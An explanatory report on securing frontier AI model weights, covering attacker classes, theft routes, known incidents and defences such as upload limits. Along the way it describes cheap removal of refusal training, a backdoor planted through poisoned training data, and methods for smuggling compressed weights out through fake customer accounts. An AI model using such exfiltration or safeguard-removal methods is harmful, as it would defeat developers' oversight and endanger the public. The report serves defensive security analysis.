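# The security of AI model weights and unreleased models

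## What are model weights, and what can a developer lose?

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that are set during training. Anyone who copies them and has a description of the model's network can run the model without having paid to create it. The most capable models come from a small group of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these companies keep the weights of their best models private. Weight security means stopping both outsiders and insiders from copying or altering the weights. Most of its methods come from ordinary information security, but weights are an unusual asset because they cost a great deal to produce, cost little to use, and fit on a pocket-sized drive. RAND (2024), a US research organisation whose scale of security levels assessors now apply to AI companies, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's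 work.

### How training produces the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network: many layers of simple units, with connections running from each layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, and that strength is what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, mean by a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

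output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. Training also sets the constant b, called the "bias", and RAND counts it among the weights. Weights and biases together are also called "parameters". Before training, engineers choose the architecture, which includes the number of layers and how they connect.

Training sets the values of the weights. In pre-training, the long first stage, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and measures the error. It then works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. The program does this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

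Next, in post-training, developers train the same network further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, partly to make it a useful assistant and partly to make it decline harmful requests. This refusal training only adjusts the same weights a little further, and adds no separate component that someone could lock in place.

### Why running a model is cheap

RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years. If that growth continued, the largest models would cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027. In a chart extending to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times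 as much as GPT-4's, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Those sums cover only the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Someone who steals the finished weights gets the model without paying for the research or the final run.

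The remaining computation is inference, which means using a trained model, and it is small compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, producing one token takes about 2 × N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in use, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is 6 rather than 2 because working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and is trained on 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run therefore takes as much arithmetic as 60 billion such answers.

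Prices are further evidence of this. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 online for anyone to download. When Willison (2026) wrote about it that month in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven providers were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own rate of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) written.

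RAND points out that a thief would also need chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The chips for a very large model are expensive, though they cost far less than a training cluster. The architecture is easier to get, because many employees need to know it, an engineer could memorize it before leaving, and a skilled person may be able to infer it from how the weights are arranged.

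### How big the file is

The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes. Two bytes per parameter is a common format. For a model with one trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's earlier *Kimi-K2* (2025), that gives

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on a single drive of a kind that any electronics shop sells.

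Developers can also store each number at lower precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, and stores most weights in four bits, or half a byte. At half a byte each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The format also stores a shared scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers, which brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes. Willison gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes, and the difference is presumably due to parts of the network that Moonshot kept at higher precision. At two bytes per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

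So the file is trivial to carry once someone has it. But RAND thinks its size helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than one of a few pages of code.

### Closed-weight, open-weight and unreleased models

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers, and some developers also let them adjust the model through a controlled service. Anthropic's Claude models work this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, and run them on their own machines. Open-weight is a looser term than open source, because the developer may hold back the training code and data.

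An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, although staff, contractors or chosen partners may. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Such models can be more capable than any model on sale, and protecting them raises distinct problems.

Weight security concerns closed-weight and unreleased models. As RAND notes, there is no benefit in guarding a particular copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

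### Why safeguards do not travel with stolen weights

Developers of closed-weight models control how people use them mainly by controlling the servers. Software on those servers checks the account behind each request, screens the request and the answer, and keeps a record that staff can act on. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The weights file contains none of this software, so someone who runs the model elsewhere does so without these checks, and the developer has no record of the use.

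Refusal training goes along with the file, since it consists only of adjusted weights, but it is cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing, using a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with about a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues found that further training weakens a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, so people can damage them without meaning to. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and retraining a bigger one costs more. But even a thousand times Lermen's cost would be less than $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

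CBS News describes "abliteration", a now-established process that makes a model stop refusing requests, and counts more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

Attackers can get past the protections on closed models. *MAIAM* also lists an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, and attackers still use prompts to overcome closed models' refusals fairly often. But a developer that runs the only copy can then close the attacker's account and fix the fault for every user at once.

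Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might survive a theft better than other safeguards, because it leaves less for retraining to bring back. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, although it may also remove some useful abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an earlier publication in the same series, judged the protective techniques for open-weight models immature overall. A company that never intends to publish a model has less reason to use them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen closed weights could come without any of the mitigations that exist for open ones.

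### Five kinds of loss

File theft is one of several things that can go wrong for a developer, and these tend to be conflated in headlines. They differ in what the other party obtains, and therefore in what the developer can do about it.

The most serious loss of control occurs when someone copies the weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently. The clearer case is Meta's language model, which appeared online in March 2023. Hosting sites can remove a leaked file, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already stored a copy keeps it. If a thief keeps the copy secret, the developer is even worse off because it doesn't know who has the file.

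From the outside, unauthorised use of a model looks similar to theft of its weights, even though the weights stay where they are. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, recounts how members of a private chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member had access through a job with an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location from what it knew of the company's habits. Although the headline says "leaked", nobody has reported that the weights were taken. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. A developer can end this kind of loss by revoking the access, but it has to discover the intrusion first, and the group was still using Mythos when the story broke.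 The developer also cannot take back answers the intruders have already collected.

A rival can imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. The rival's model behaves like the original, but the rival never obtains the original weights. The developer can limit the damage by cutting off the accounts, but it has no control over the exchanges already collected or any model trained on them.

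A developer can also lose algorithmic insights, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train better models. An engineer who remembers which experiments worked can take that knowledge to a new employer without copying any files. Suppliers can leak insights too. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the theft of a reported four terabytes from Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI models and handles data from the companies that develop them. It is unclear what the stolen data revealed about training methods, but it exposed the naming conventions that helped the Mythos group. Leaked knowledge is as hard to get back as a leaked file, although it becomes outdated as methods change. In one respect it is worth more than the weights. A stolen model stays roughly as good as it was on the day of the theft, but a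 rival who knows what works can skip much of the exploration that took up most of OpenAI's $5 billion and build the next model.

After tampering, the developer still has its weights but can no longer trust them. Suppose an insider slips altered examples into the training data so that the model writes sound code unless a request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. Bengio and colleagues give hidden code that allows unauthorised control as an example of such interference. In principle this is the most reversible loss on the list, since the developer can restore a clean earlier copy or retrain from the last point it trusts. But someone has to notice the tampering first, and this kind of hidden behaviour is designed to escape detection during testing. Restoring the weights also doesn't fix the faulty code that customers have already installed.

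### Why the public has a stake

A company that loses its weights loses revenue and some of its lead, but others bear most of the harm that a person with an unguarded copy might do. If criminals used a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers to be careful about how they offer a model. RAND also distinguishes the commercial motive for security, which has always existed, from the interests of the wider public. Anthropic itself describes protecting the most powerful models as a matter of national security, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

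Tampering spreads in a similar way. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that an organisation may now rely on one model for customer service, software development and data analysis, so a fault in it can affect all three.

How much a theft would hurt the public depends especially on how far the model exceeds what anyone can already download. There is also a serious case for sharing weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that defenders need access to models as capable as the attackers', and that open weights let more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Even if the signatories are right, a theft is a poor substitute for a release because it gives the model to the thief but not to the defenders.

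A company acting in its own interest would therefore spend less on security than the public would want. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for firms that sell AI security services, want governments to help pay for protections that no single developer could justify commercially.

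## Who would steal a model, by what routes, and has it happened?

How much protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. A hobbyist trying leaked passwords calls for different defences from an intelligence agency that can bribe staff and tap phone lines. In its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND divided possible thieves into five classes, listed 38 routes they might take, and asked experts which class could manage which route. Publicly known incidents give some idea of how well this scheme matches real attacks, but they are a poor guide to the most capable attackers.

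### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each class describes an operation by how many people work on it, for how long, with how much money, and with what already in place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on research secrets, uses the same definitions.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget up to | Head start | Typical attackers |
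|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional experience | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; better hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
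| OC4 | 100 people experienced in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes apply to operations, so one organisation can appear in several. RAND thinks a leading cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 for a handful of targets. The little public information about state activity makes this plausible. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and North Korea allegedly spends the equivalent of $400 million to $800 million on hacking.

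A state could have reason to steal a model whose final training run cost a few hundred million dollars, even if the theft could cost up to $1 billion. It already has much of what it needs and can use the same software flaws, front companies and trained agents for many operations, so adding one more target costs far less than that. A state that can't buy enough advanced chips may also value a frontier model at much more than its developer paid to train it.

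A senior researcher who wants to steal a model may have no hacking skills and no budget, but RAND puts that person in OC3 alongside criminal gangs of ten professionals, because a company has to invest about as much to stop one as the other. The defences against the two only partly overlap.

The scheme also predates AI systems that can do much of an attacker's work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had a larger token budget, which let them process more text. RAND's classes tie skill to headcount. If spending on computing can replace some of the people, an operation with one hacker, as in OC2, may achieve things that RAND expected only from the ten in OC3.

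### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND sorts the routes into nine categories. Most of its examples come from outside AI, because it wanted evidence that someone had already used each route. It included a few routes without such evidence because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, and some others because several experts said states had used them in secret.

| Category | Routes | An example |
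|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Thieves got into the password manager LastPass through an out-of-date media program on an employee's home computer |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | A hacker entered Uber in 2022 with deceptive messages aimed at staff |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The SolarWinds hackers forged the digital tokens that Microsoft's cloud accepts as proof of identity |
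| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data in 2023 by giving an access token overly broad permissions |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Researchers recovered one component of several OpenAI models by querying them as ordinary customers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | The security firm ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that reach offline networks on USB devices |
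| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Thieves reached customer data at the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for over a decade |

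A real theft would usually combine several of these. Someone might trick an employee into giving up a password, use it to reach an internal network, and exploit a software flaw there to get near the weights. A defender therefore has several chances to stop an attack, but a strong defense against one kind of attack does little against another. Excellent software security won't help if a researcher has left a copy of the weights on a badly protected server. Even a careful company can expose a lot of data without noticing. The 38 terabytes Microsoft exposed by mistake are more than twenty times the size of the Kimi K3 download.

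Some routes are cheap. RAND mentions a USB cable, sold for $180, that hides a chip giving an attacker remote control of a computer. A military takeover of a data centre is at the expensive end, but soldiers did break into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

Using many zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, is the route that most clearly separates states from other attackers. Each one sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A company can plan for an attacker who has two by adding more barriers than two flaws can get through, but an attacker with fifty can also disable the monitoring software. Chinese law requires people who find such flaws to tell the state before they tell the maker, so RAND expects the Chinese government to learn of most flaws reported from China before anyone has fixed them.

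Recruiting an insider is also less risky than most people imagine, because the recruiter can hide their work for a foreign government and pose as someone the employee is likely to sympathise with. For example, the recruiter could approach an engineer who thinks AI is moving too fast and pretend to belong to a campaign to slow it down. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious source of risk.

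### How likely is each route to work?

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and six were government specialists in national security. The researchers asked them to score the feasibility of each route for each class of attacker from 1 (low) to 5 (high), then circulated draft scores and held workshops where the experts could debate them. To illustrate the scores when it announced the study, RAND (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

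These numbers are expert judgements. Nobody has counted how often attackers try each route or how often they succeed. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores, so RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND overruled experts where the facts contradicted them, for instance when someone called a route infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it.

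It is also easy to misread what the scores measure. Each one is the chance that a single operation completes one useful step towards the weights, against an average technology company with only basic protection. A frontier developer should be a harder target than that. The whole theft is also less likely than any one step. If it takes five steps and an attacker has an 80 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing all five is

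0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Repeated attempts work in the attacker's favour. If each full operation had only a 10 per cent chance of success and a state tried 20 times, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the attempts are independent, when a company that catches one attempt will probably fix the weakness before the next. Still, a state that can run a hundred operations a year can succeed even if each one is unlikely to work.

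The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed about physical break-ins, supply chains and espionage, and most of all about what leading states can do, so the scores are least certain for OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for the best models. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody knew. Opinions on whether an attacker could reconstruct a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Eight routes scored as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for one of the two state classes, and a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

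The five grades of protection that RAND matched to its attackers are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that RAND defines the attackers with definite numbers but gives no probability for its claim that a given grade can "likely" stop them. One company could take "likely" to mean 60 per cent and another 95.

### What people have taken so far

The two known leaks of leading models' weights involved people who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the complete weights on the message board 4chan. In the other case, which RAND counts only as arguable, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked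 a model. The leaked weights were usable, but they were a compressed version of an older model rather than Mistral's latest work.

There is no well-documented public case of someone breaking into a closed-weight developer and stealing its model weights. Neither case was like this, and the other incidents involved different kinds of loss.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. By the following spring he had copied more than a thousand, according to US prosecutors. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them to train models. The charges did not concern model weights. While still at Google, Ding was also setting up an AI company in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He fits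 RAND's description of an insider well, since he had legitimate access.

In a more recent insider case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9, 2026, and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case is unresolved. TechSpot reported that month that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to record conversations, which can reveal research plans and training methods but can't transmit a weights file of a terabyte or more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, for research secrets, experts worried most about this sort of leak, because a valuable idea may take only a few sentences to explain.

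Outsiders gained access to Anthropic through its suppliers twice in 2026. In April, as described earlier, a private chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, according to a source, the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Its members reportedly asked Mythos only for harmless things such as simple websites. According to Tom's Hardware, they did this to keep Anthropic from noticing them. They apparently could use the models but did not get the weights. Both outlets rely on the same Bloomberg story, so the claim about other models rests on a single source.

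The group probably had only the money and hacking skill of RAND's OC1 or OC2 classes, but one member's job gave it insider access to start from. RAND's classes are a poor guide to cases like this, where a contractor's ordinary login is more useful than a large budget.

The second, more professional intrusion was by Cathedral, a security start-up testing Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its human researchers tried for a few days and failed. Then its AI agents found a way in through another company's business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages, along with contact information and basic account records for some customers and partners. They did not reach source code or model weights. Anthropic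 described the systems involved as a limited set used for sales, human resources and IT, and accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

An unnamed US official concluded that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could manage this, China might not be far behind, but that description understates Cathedral's capabilities. The company does offensive and defensive work for the US military. It had raised $160 million, according to *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In RAND's terms it looks more like OC3 than OC1. The intrusion supports RAND's warning about suppliers and the suggestion that AI agents can replace skilled staff. It is weaker evidence about the security of the weights, because nobody outside the two companies knows how isolated the systems Cathedral entered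 were from those where Anthropic keeps its models.

Developers have also exposed internal material by mistake. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic published the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, inside a public software package. Anthropic blamed human error in preparing the release and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The roughly half a million lines of code were for the program that customers run on their own computers, and the Claude model it uses stayed on Anthropic's servers. In a smaller mistake, OpenAI briefly listed unreleased models in the menu of its programming tool, Codex. A menu entry reveals a model's name and, if it works, lets people send the model questions, but it does not let them download the weights.

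### Does the lack of known thefts mean that models are safe?

Frontier weights are now worth billions and RAND lists 38 ways to get at them, but almost no thefts are publicly known. The weights may be harder to steal than the list suggests, or someone may have stolen them and kept quiet. A thief can copy data and leave the original in place, so the owner wouldn't notice anything missing.

How reassuring the silence should be depends on how likely a theft would have been to come out. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that a certain kind of attacker has stolen a frontier model. Call *d* the probability that such a theft would be public by now. After hearing of none, that person should revise the chance of a theft to

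(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

If *d* is 90 per cent, the chance falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If *d* is only 10 per cent, it falls to 47 per cent, and they have learned almost nothing from the silence. The starting chance of 50 per cent is arbitrary, but silence is weaker evidence when *d* is low whatever the starting chance.

For amateurs and activists, *d* is probably high because they tend to publish what they take, which is how the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model became known. It is probably fairly high for criminals too, because they have to sell a stolen model or threaten its owner to make money from it, and both involve telling someone. So the public record is decent evidence that these kinds of attackers have not obtained the best closed models.

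The lack of public reports is much weaker evidence about theft by states than by other attackers, because an intelligence service has every reason to run a stolen model on its own machines and tell nobody. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most such intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A Chinese group used a software flaw it had obtained from the US National Security Agency for at least four years before outsiders discovered the flaw. An earlier RAND study estimated that outsiders typically detect a flaw five years after an attacker finds it. If thefts of weights took as long to detect, one from 2023 would become public in 2028.

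The incidents above came to light in ways that a careful thief working for a government would have avoided. In most of them, the public learned of the loss from the people responsible for it. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files. Someone told Bloomberg about the Mythos group. Cathedral reported its own intrusion, and Anthropic says that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity by then and that it cut off access the same day. Google has one of the best security teams in the world, but it found Ding's early uploads only at the end of 2023, about nineteen months after he began, and only after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up.

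None of this is evidence that a theft has happened. RAND's experts were talking about state hacking in general, and nobody has said publicly that they know of stolen frontier weights. State hacking is also sometimes discovered, as when Google announced in 2010 that attackers based in China had broken into its systems and taken intellectual property. And a state might not have bothered to steal weights, because a stolen model becomes outdated within months, and a rival can get some of the same benefit at much less risk by imitating a model through its public service. A state might also prefer to steal research secrets, which are smaller and stay useful for longer.

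A developer can judge better than the public whether its weights have been stolen. If it keeps them on a few machines and records every attempt to read them, a thief would have to alter or evade those records to go unnoticed. In the Cathedral case, according to 24 Chasa, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. Such a statement is only as reliable as the records behind it, because a company that doesn't know how many copies of a model it has, or who has opened them, could honestly say the same thing after a theft.

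## How hard is it to copy the weights out of a data centre?

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that a thief who has broken into the machines holding a model can get the weights out only by having someone carry a drive out of the building or by sending the data over the internet. Because the weights file is so large, a defender who restricts outgoing traffic can make an online transfer slow enough to interrupt.

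### How an egress limit works

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works by making a thief wait:

transfer time = file size ÷ rate that escapes notice

Take the two-terabyte file of a model with a trillion parameters, and suppose a thief can send one megabit per second without anyone noticing, which is less than a video stream uses. Two terabytes are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the transfer takes

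1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 185 days.

Transferring the full-size file takes about half a year, which gives the developer that long to notice, and the model may be outdated by the time the transfer finishes. If the thief can shrink the file sixteenfold, the transfer takes only about 12 days.

A limit on the data leaving a data centre can be an alarm or a hard cap. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes an alarm that blocks traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. A thief who stays below the threshold can keep taking data. A hard cap gives a firmer guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

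A hard cap on uploads is practical only if the answers sent to customers don't add up to much more data than the weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that this is plausible for a developer's best model. If customers wanted far more text from a model than it had read in training, the developer would usually do better to spend more on training. A common training recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of tokens a model generates should be very roughly comparable to its number of parameters.

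Compressing the answers would also slow a theft. Greenblatt quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word that is 600 gigabytes, so two terabytes of text would leave every three or four days. In an experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger compressed a model's answers to less than one bit per token by using a weaker model's predictions to encode them. At one bit per token, OpenAI's daily output would shrink to about 17 gigabytes. Even a thief who could use all of that traffic would need about 120 days to send two terabytes.

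Greenblatt put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to steal the weights physically at about 25 per cent, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60 per cent. Greenblatt later became less optimistic because developers had turned to smaller models. In the original post, Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 terabytes, whereas the Kimi K3 download is 1.56 terabytes.

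### How small can a thief make the file?

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much compression helps a thief. They assume that an attacker already controls a server with the weights but cannot enter the building, and that the defender inspects outgoing traffic. The attacker therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers they receive. The number of days this takes is

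*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*),

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing on any day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, Brown and colleagues assume up to 200,000 accounts, up to a tenth of each answer available for hidden data, and compression to 1/32 of the original size. Their upper values give these times:

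| What each account receives per day | Full-size weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1 per cent chance of detection per day, an attacker limited to text would succeed 0.2 per cent of the time with the full-size weights and 83 per cent of the time with the compressed ones. The second figure drops to 15 per cent if the chance of detection is 1 per cent per day. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the extra risk of detection when an attacker becomes more active, so the table understates the risk of detection for the fastest thefts.

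The table also shows that the kind of output matters as much as compression. If a developer sends video from the machines that hold its language model, a thief has far more traffic in which to hide the copied weights. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers, with a limited connection to those that produce speech and images.

Is 32-fold compression realistic? Companies already compress models about fourfold to run them cheaply, but those versions have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it with further training. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent:

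| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, which the paper rounds up to a sixteenfold reduction. The larger model lost 22 points under milder compression, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper end is indirect. Llama-3-70B's weights still closely matched the originals after 160-fold compression, but Brown and colleagues did not fully test what the compressed model could do. Nobody has published such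 a test on a frontier model.

These ratios also start from 16 bits per weight. Moonshot already stores most of Kimi K3's weights in four bits, so compressing to 1.15 bits per weight would only shrink the download to about 400 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of its present size.

A developer should limit how fast data can leave the data centre unnoticed, and base that limit on the smallest version of the model that would be worth stealing. For the theft of a two-terabyte file to take at least a year, the limit has to be about 500 kilobits per second. If a thief can shrink the file sixteenfold, the limit falls to about 32 kilobits per second, which is slower than a dial-up modem.

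### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights themselves. They trained a small model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. That would add about a day to the 12-day transfer in the earlier example.

Another defence changes the model's weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way for an attacker to convert the pieces back into a common form. Their method took little computation for one layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

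They were most positive about forensic watermarks, which are faint patterns in the weights that identify a particular copy. Their watermark holds a 128-bit message recording when and where the copy was made. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the full message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Heavy compression might also damage the watermark, since compression discards fine detail. And a watermark only helps if the owner can examine the stolen weights, which is unlikely when a state runs them in secret.

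### Why serving customers makes a limit harder to hold

A cluster used only for training serves no customers, so its normal outgoing traffic is things like logs and test results. A low limit on outgoing data therefore causes little trouble, and a large transfer stands out. The main exception is the finished model, which has to be copied to the servers that will run it. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) add in *CloakLM* that training usually takes place on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, and that the weights change constantly during it. To serve customers, developers put fixed copies on many machines, often rented and in shared data centres, and leave them there for long periods.

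*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers send out hundreds of gigabytes a day from their inference servers. It also describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. A limit on each server's traffic might miss this, so the developer has to count traffic across all of them.

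One response is to send less data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg and colleagues tested an extreme version in which a weaker model outside the protected area, Claude Haiku, improves its attempt at a problem using only ten yes-or-no answers sent by a strong model, Claude Opus. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model had solved, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent with this help on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones.

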